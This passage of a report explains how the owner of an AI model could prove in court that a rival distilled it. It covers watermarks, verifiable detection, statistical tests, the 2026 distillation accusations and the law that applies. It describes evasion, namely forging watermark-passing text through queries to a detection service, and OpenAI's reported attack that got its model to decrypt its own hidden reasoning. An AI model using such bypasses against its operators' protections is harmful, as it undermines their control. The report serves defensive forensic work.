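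It would help more if an owner who suspects an account of harvesting answers marked that account's answers with a key used nowhere else. Other customers' text would not carry this mark, so a match would point to that account's answers, although the account holder might have published or sold them. Claude's watermark does not currently work this way, and it doesn't identify the customer.

Marked web text could also interfere with the test. Basin alignment removes the directions in which ordinary, supposedly clean models vary. If those models have learned the owner's mark from the web, this step could remove part of the evidence. An owner could guard against this by keeping a set of models released before the mark came into use.

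### Checking a mark without revealing the secret

To convince a judge, an owner usually has to reveal a secret, and a trigger set is little use once a thief has seen it. *iSeal* (2025) adds that thieves can share the prompts and responses they see during tests, so one dispute can spoil the evidence for others. An owner with several trigger sets should commit to each one separately, so that opening one commitment does not reveal the other sets.

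The key to a text watermark is even more sensitive, because anyone who has it can produce marked text and check whether their edits have removed the mark. The owner could keep the key and run the test privately, but then the judge has to trust the owner, who is a party to the dispute.

*VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to stop owners from choosing a green-list watermark's key or test settings after seeing the suspect model's answers. Before using the watermark, the owner publishes a signed record that commits to the secret key and fixes every detail of the test, including the window length, the share of green tokens and the significance level. Without this record, an owner could try 1,000 keys on the answers and would expect one to give a p-value of 0.001 or less by chance.

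To test a text, the judge lists each distinct combination of window and token and disguises it with a random number. The owner's detection service applies the secret key to the disguised items and returns the results with a proof that it used the key that matches the published record. The judge checks the proof, removes the disguise, learns which tokens are green and calculates the p-value. This keeps the text hidden from the service and the key hidden from the judge. The service can refuse to answer, but it can't give a false answer that passes the judge's check. Anyone with the text, the exchange and the published record can repeat the check later without contacting the owner.

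At a significance level of 10⁻⁵, VOW wrongly flagged six of a million unmarked texts, fewer than the expected ten or so. It detected 99.4% of marked texts 200 tokens long. The watermark lowered a small model's accuracy on GSM8K from 81% to 78%.

Luan and colleagues designed VOW for organisations that check their own documents and did not test it on student models. It could be adapted to them, because the word-count test for student models also counts green tokens among distinct combinations of window and token. At the reported speed of 62 milliseconds per 500 tokens, checking a million tokens from a suspect model would take about two minutes, plus network delays. The published record would also have to include the rule that skips windows copied from the prompt. The judge should collect the suspect model's answers personally, because the owner holds the key and could easily supply marked text.

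Someone who can query VOW's detection service freely can use its replies to write text that passes the test without having the key. In the experiments, all 1,000 texts written this way passed. A detection service could normally watch for suspicious series of queries, but VOW keeps their content private, so an owner would need to limit who can use the service and how often.

VOW also does not cover the stronger tests for student models. For basin alignment, a judge would need separate proof that the owner treated the real key and the decoys alike. VOW works only with green-list watermarks, so the SynthID-Text watermarks that Google and Anthropic use would need different cryptography.

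## Putting a case together

The strongest evidence depends on random choices the owner made before the theft, so an owner who starts preparing only when a suspect appears has few options.

### A checklist from training to hearing

Before release, the owner should:

- set aside a random selection of whole documents, keep it secret and train nothing on it
- draw watermark keys, trigger labels and canaries at random
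- record the order of the training data
- post a separate dated commitment to each secret
- make fine-tuned, compressed and distilled copies of the model, and measure how often each test detects them

On suspecting a theft, the owner should:

- decide whether the claim concerns data, outputs or weights, and choose a test that supports it
- fix the questions, the number of queries and the threshold in writing before querying the suspect model
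- preserve the records of suspicious accounts, including the answers they received
- have a neutral party collect the suspect model's answers, because its maker can change or withdraw the model

At the hearing, the owner should:

- run the same test on several independent models, some of them trained on similar data, and let the judge choose them
- disclose every test on every suspect, including those that found nothing
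- let the accused company's expert repeat the test
- address innocent explanations, such as licensed text that already carried the mark

The written plan takes almost no effort to prepare, and it stops an owner from trying two tests in five domains and showing the judge only the best result.

An owner who becomes suspicious while an account is still active can also build a held-out set from its traffic. For each question, the owner generates two answers with the same settings, tosses a coin to decide which one to send, and stores the other. If the suspect model never trained on the answers sent, it should give the sent answer the higher probability about half the time, because the coin tosses have no connection with it. With 10,000 pairs, the expected count is 5,000 and the standard deviation is 50. A count of 5,200 would give a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁵.

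This test needs the suspect model's probabilities, which anyone can compute if the weights are published. The coin toss guarantees the false-positive rate, but the detection rate is unknown, because none of the published experiments on distilled language models used such pairs.

### One case in numbers

Suppose that, before any test, the owner has grounds to put the chance that a competitor trained on the owner's answers at 10%. Suppose also that the test performs about as well as basin alignment with three-token windows, so its detection rate is 80%, 65% or 45%, depending on the threshold.

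Among 1,000 such suspects, 100 would be guilty and 900 innocent. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test would flag 65 of the guilty and 9 of the innocent. A flagged suspect is therefore guilty with a probability of 65/74, or 88%. Of the 926 it would not flag, 35, or about 4%, would be guilty. The last column of the table shows what happens if the owner tests 20 innocent suspects.

| False-positive rate | Detection rate | Probability of theft after a positive | Probability of theft after a negative | Chance of a false accusation among 20 innocent suspects |
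|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 64% | 2% | 64% |
| 1% | 65% | 88% | 4% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 45% | 98% | 6% | 2% |

At the strictest threshold, a positive result is very convincing, but a negative result only lowers the probability of theft from 10% to about 6%.

The starting probability of theft matters just as much. If the owner had no particular reason to suspect theft and started at 1%, a positive result at the 1% false-positive rate would mean a 40% chance of theft. If account records had already made theft as likely as not, the same result would mean a 98% chance. The judge should therefore ask what the owner knew before testing, and make sure that nobody counts the account records again as separate evidence.

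A positive result is also less convincing if further training has probably hidden the mark. With basin alignment, the detection rate after training on programming and science was at most 2%. At that detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate, a positive result would raise the probability of theft only from 10% to 18%.

The table also leaves out innocent models that picked up the mark from the web. If another 2% of innocent competitors tested positive for this reason, the probability of theft after a positive test at the strictest threshold would fall from 98% to 70%.

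### What the 2026 accusations rested on

The best-known distillation accusations of 2026 relied on records of accounts and traffic. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It linked the accounts to the three companies through IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from partners that had seen the same activity.

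Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched details of the Moonshot requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and compared their timing with the company's public product plans. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

If these records are accurate, they are good evidence of who sent the prompts but much weaker evidence of what happened to the answers. Anthropic inferred the purpose from huge numbers of repetitive prompts about a few valuable skills, including some that asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer. It did not report testing any of the three companies' models, and it published a summary instead of the records.

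OpenAI's accusation has a similar gap. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September 2026, describes a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked the model to decrypt it in another. OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the operation.

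OpenAI blamed a "core cluster" of the activity on people working for Moonshot. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for this and declined to share more "for security reasons". OpenAI called the activity "consistent with adversarial distillation", a more cautious claim than saying a particular model trained on the stolen reasoning. The campaign's modest size doesn't count against the accusation, because a few thousand reasoning traces can be enough to train a student model. But the report contains no result from a Moonshot model.

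The NSA, CISA and FBI go further in their joint advisory of 8 September by naming the models that allegedly resulted. They accuse Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and DeepSeek of using several American models to train R1 and V3. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the warning signs behind such claims, including accounts with similar registration and payment details, frequent switching between models, and thousands to millions of queries on a single topic. SecureWorld's detailed summary mentions no test of a suspect model.

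The advisory's dates are hard to reconcile. The agencies say DeepSeek collected training data for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of sources includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after the original R1 in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but in a court case the accused company would certainly question the discrepancy.

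High traffic also has innocent explanations. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) notes that large corporate customers can produce some of the same signals. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax also used Claude Code for its own software development. That may have broken the rules on access, but those exchanges were not necessarily used as training data. Software written to harvest answers would be stronger evidence of intent. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed code to access American models.

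None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. According to eSecurity Planet, China's Ministry of Commerce said on 9 September that the allegations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique.

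Moonshot employee Randy Xian had already answered the Kimi K3 accusation in July, when a White House adviser first made it. He replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The timing is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable 5's answers. It is a weaker argument against the idea that Moonshot used those answers to fine-tune a nearly finished model, which can take days instead of months.

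Anthropic could help settle the matter by testing K3 itself. The Kimi models are openly available, so it could compare how well K3 and an earlier Kimi model predict the answers Claude sent to the suspicious accounts. As a control, it could repeat the comparison with new answers to the same questions, generated by the same version of Claude with the same settings. If K3's advantage over the earlier model were unusually large on the answers actually sent, compared with the new ones, that would link the account records to the finished model. Claude's text watermark would not help, because Anthropic introduced it in August, after K3's launch.

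The advisory recommends that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which could make future cases easier to prove. SecureWorld says the changes could include a different correct line of reasoning or a different style. If a company used a secret key to choose between equally good versions, the answers would carry a mark for that account, much like the altered answers in *DAWN*. This would also be fairer than giving suspects worse answers, because, as The Next Web warns, a wrongly suspected customer would have no way of knowing about the lower quality.

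### Two disputes over open models

Two earlier disputes did involve tests of the suspect model. In May 2024, a small team that included Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about pictures. People who read its code noticed that it closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from Tsinghua University and the Beijing company ModelBest.

The strongest evidence came from ancient bamboo strips in Tsinghua's collection. The MiniCPM developers had scanned and labelled the characters on them for training but had not released the data, yet Llama3-V could read the characters too. The developers reported that the two models gave identical answers on 87% of 1,000 images, while no other pair of models they compared gave any identical answers. MiniCPM got 194 images wrong, and Llama3-V also got 182 of those wrong. Two of Llama3-V's creators apologised and withdrew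 the model.

This is close to dataset inference, but much easier to explain to a judge. Since the labelled scans were private, the Llama3-V team could not have found them on the web. Shared knowledge alone would not show whether the team had taken the data or the model. The similar code and the many identical answers suggested it had taken the model, because two models trained separately on the same images would probably differ more in their mistakes. MiniCPM was free to download, so the complaint was that the team had passed off someone else's work as its own.

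The second dispute ended less clearly. In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. For each model, the group measured how widely the weights varied in the attention parts of each layer and how this spread changed from the first layer to the last. The two patterns had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would mean a perfect match.

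Huawei replied that it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model, but acknowledged using some open-source code under licence. Critics applied HonestAGI's method to other pairs of models with no known connection and found correlations above 0.8.

Those controls seriously weaken the claim. If the spread of the weights tends to rise or fall with depth in most language models, two independent models can correlate highly. A judge would need to know how often independent models of similar design reach 0.927, and a handful of comparisons is too few to show this. The random starting weights used in the tests of Zhu and colleagues provide a much firmer basis for a p-value. But the controls don't prove that Huawei trained Pangu from scratch, and no neutral examination appears to have settled the question.

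### The law the evidence would serve

Distillation fits most easily under contract law. A company that accepts terms of use forbidding it to train competing models breaks the contract if it trains one. Account records can show who received the original model's answers, and a test of the suspect model can help show whether it was trained on them. Resellers complicate this because a proxy service, rather than the company that trained the suspect model, may have accepted the owner's terms.

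A trade-secret claim requires the owner to have kept something valuable secret. Unpublished weights and private training data are good candidates, whereas answers sold to any customer are harder to call secret. Hidden reasoning that the owner encrypts, as OpenAI does, falls in between. US federal law allows reverse engineering, so a distiller could argue that studying a product's answers is lawful. The owner could reply that the distiller obtained them through misrepresentation, for example with fraudulent accounts.

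Copyright is the weakest basis for an owner whose complaint concerns only a model's answers. Karim (2026) explains in *Stealing the mind of a machine* that US copyright requires a human author, as the court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, and does not protect ideas or methods of operation. Under traditional doctrine, training on answers written entirely by a model would therefore not infringe copyright. Copyright can protect training data that a person wrote, and dataset inference or a planted canary could help prove that a developer copied it, though the developer could still argue that the copying was lawful.

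No court appears to have ruled yet on whether dataset inference or a watermark test can prove that a model was stolen. In US federal courts, the judge would first decide whether the method is reliable enough to admit as expert evidence. The factors in the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision include whether anyone has tested the method, its known or potential error rate, and how widely experts accept it. A keyed watermark has a clear advantage on error rates. Dataset inference would be very vulnerable to the objections of Zhang and colleagues if the held-out set was assembled after the dispute began.

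If the judge admits the evidence, the owner in an ordinary civil case has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. In the worked case, even a positive result at the 5% false-positive rate gives a 64% probability of theft, which seems to be enough. But that figure assumes a 10% probability of theft before the test. If the judge thought the owner's grounds for suspicion justified a starting probability of only 5%, the same result would give 46%, and the owner would lose.
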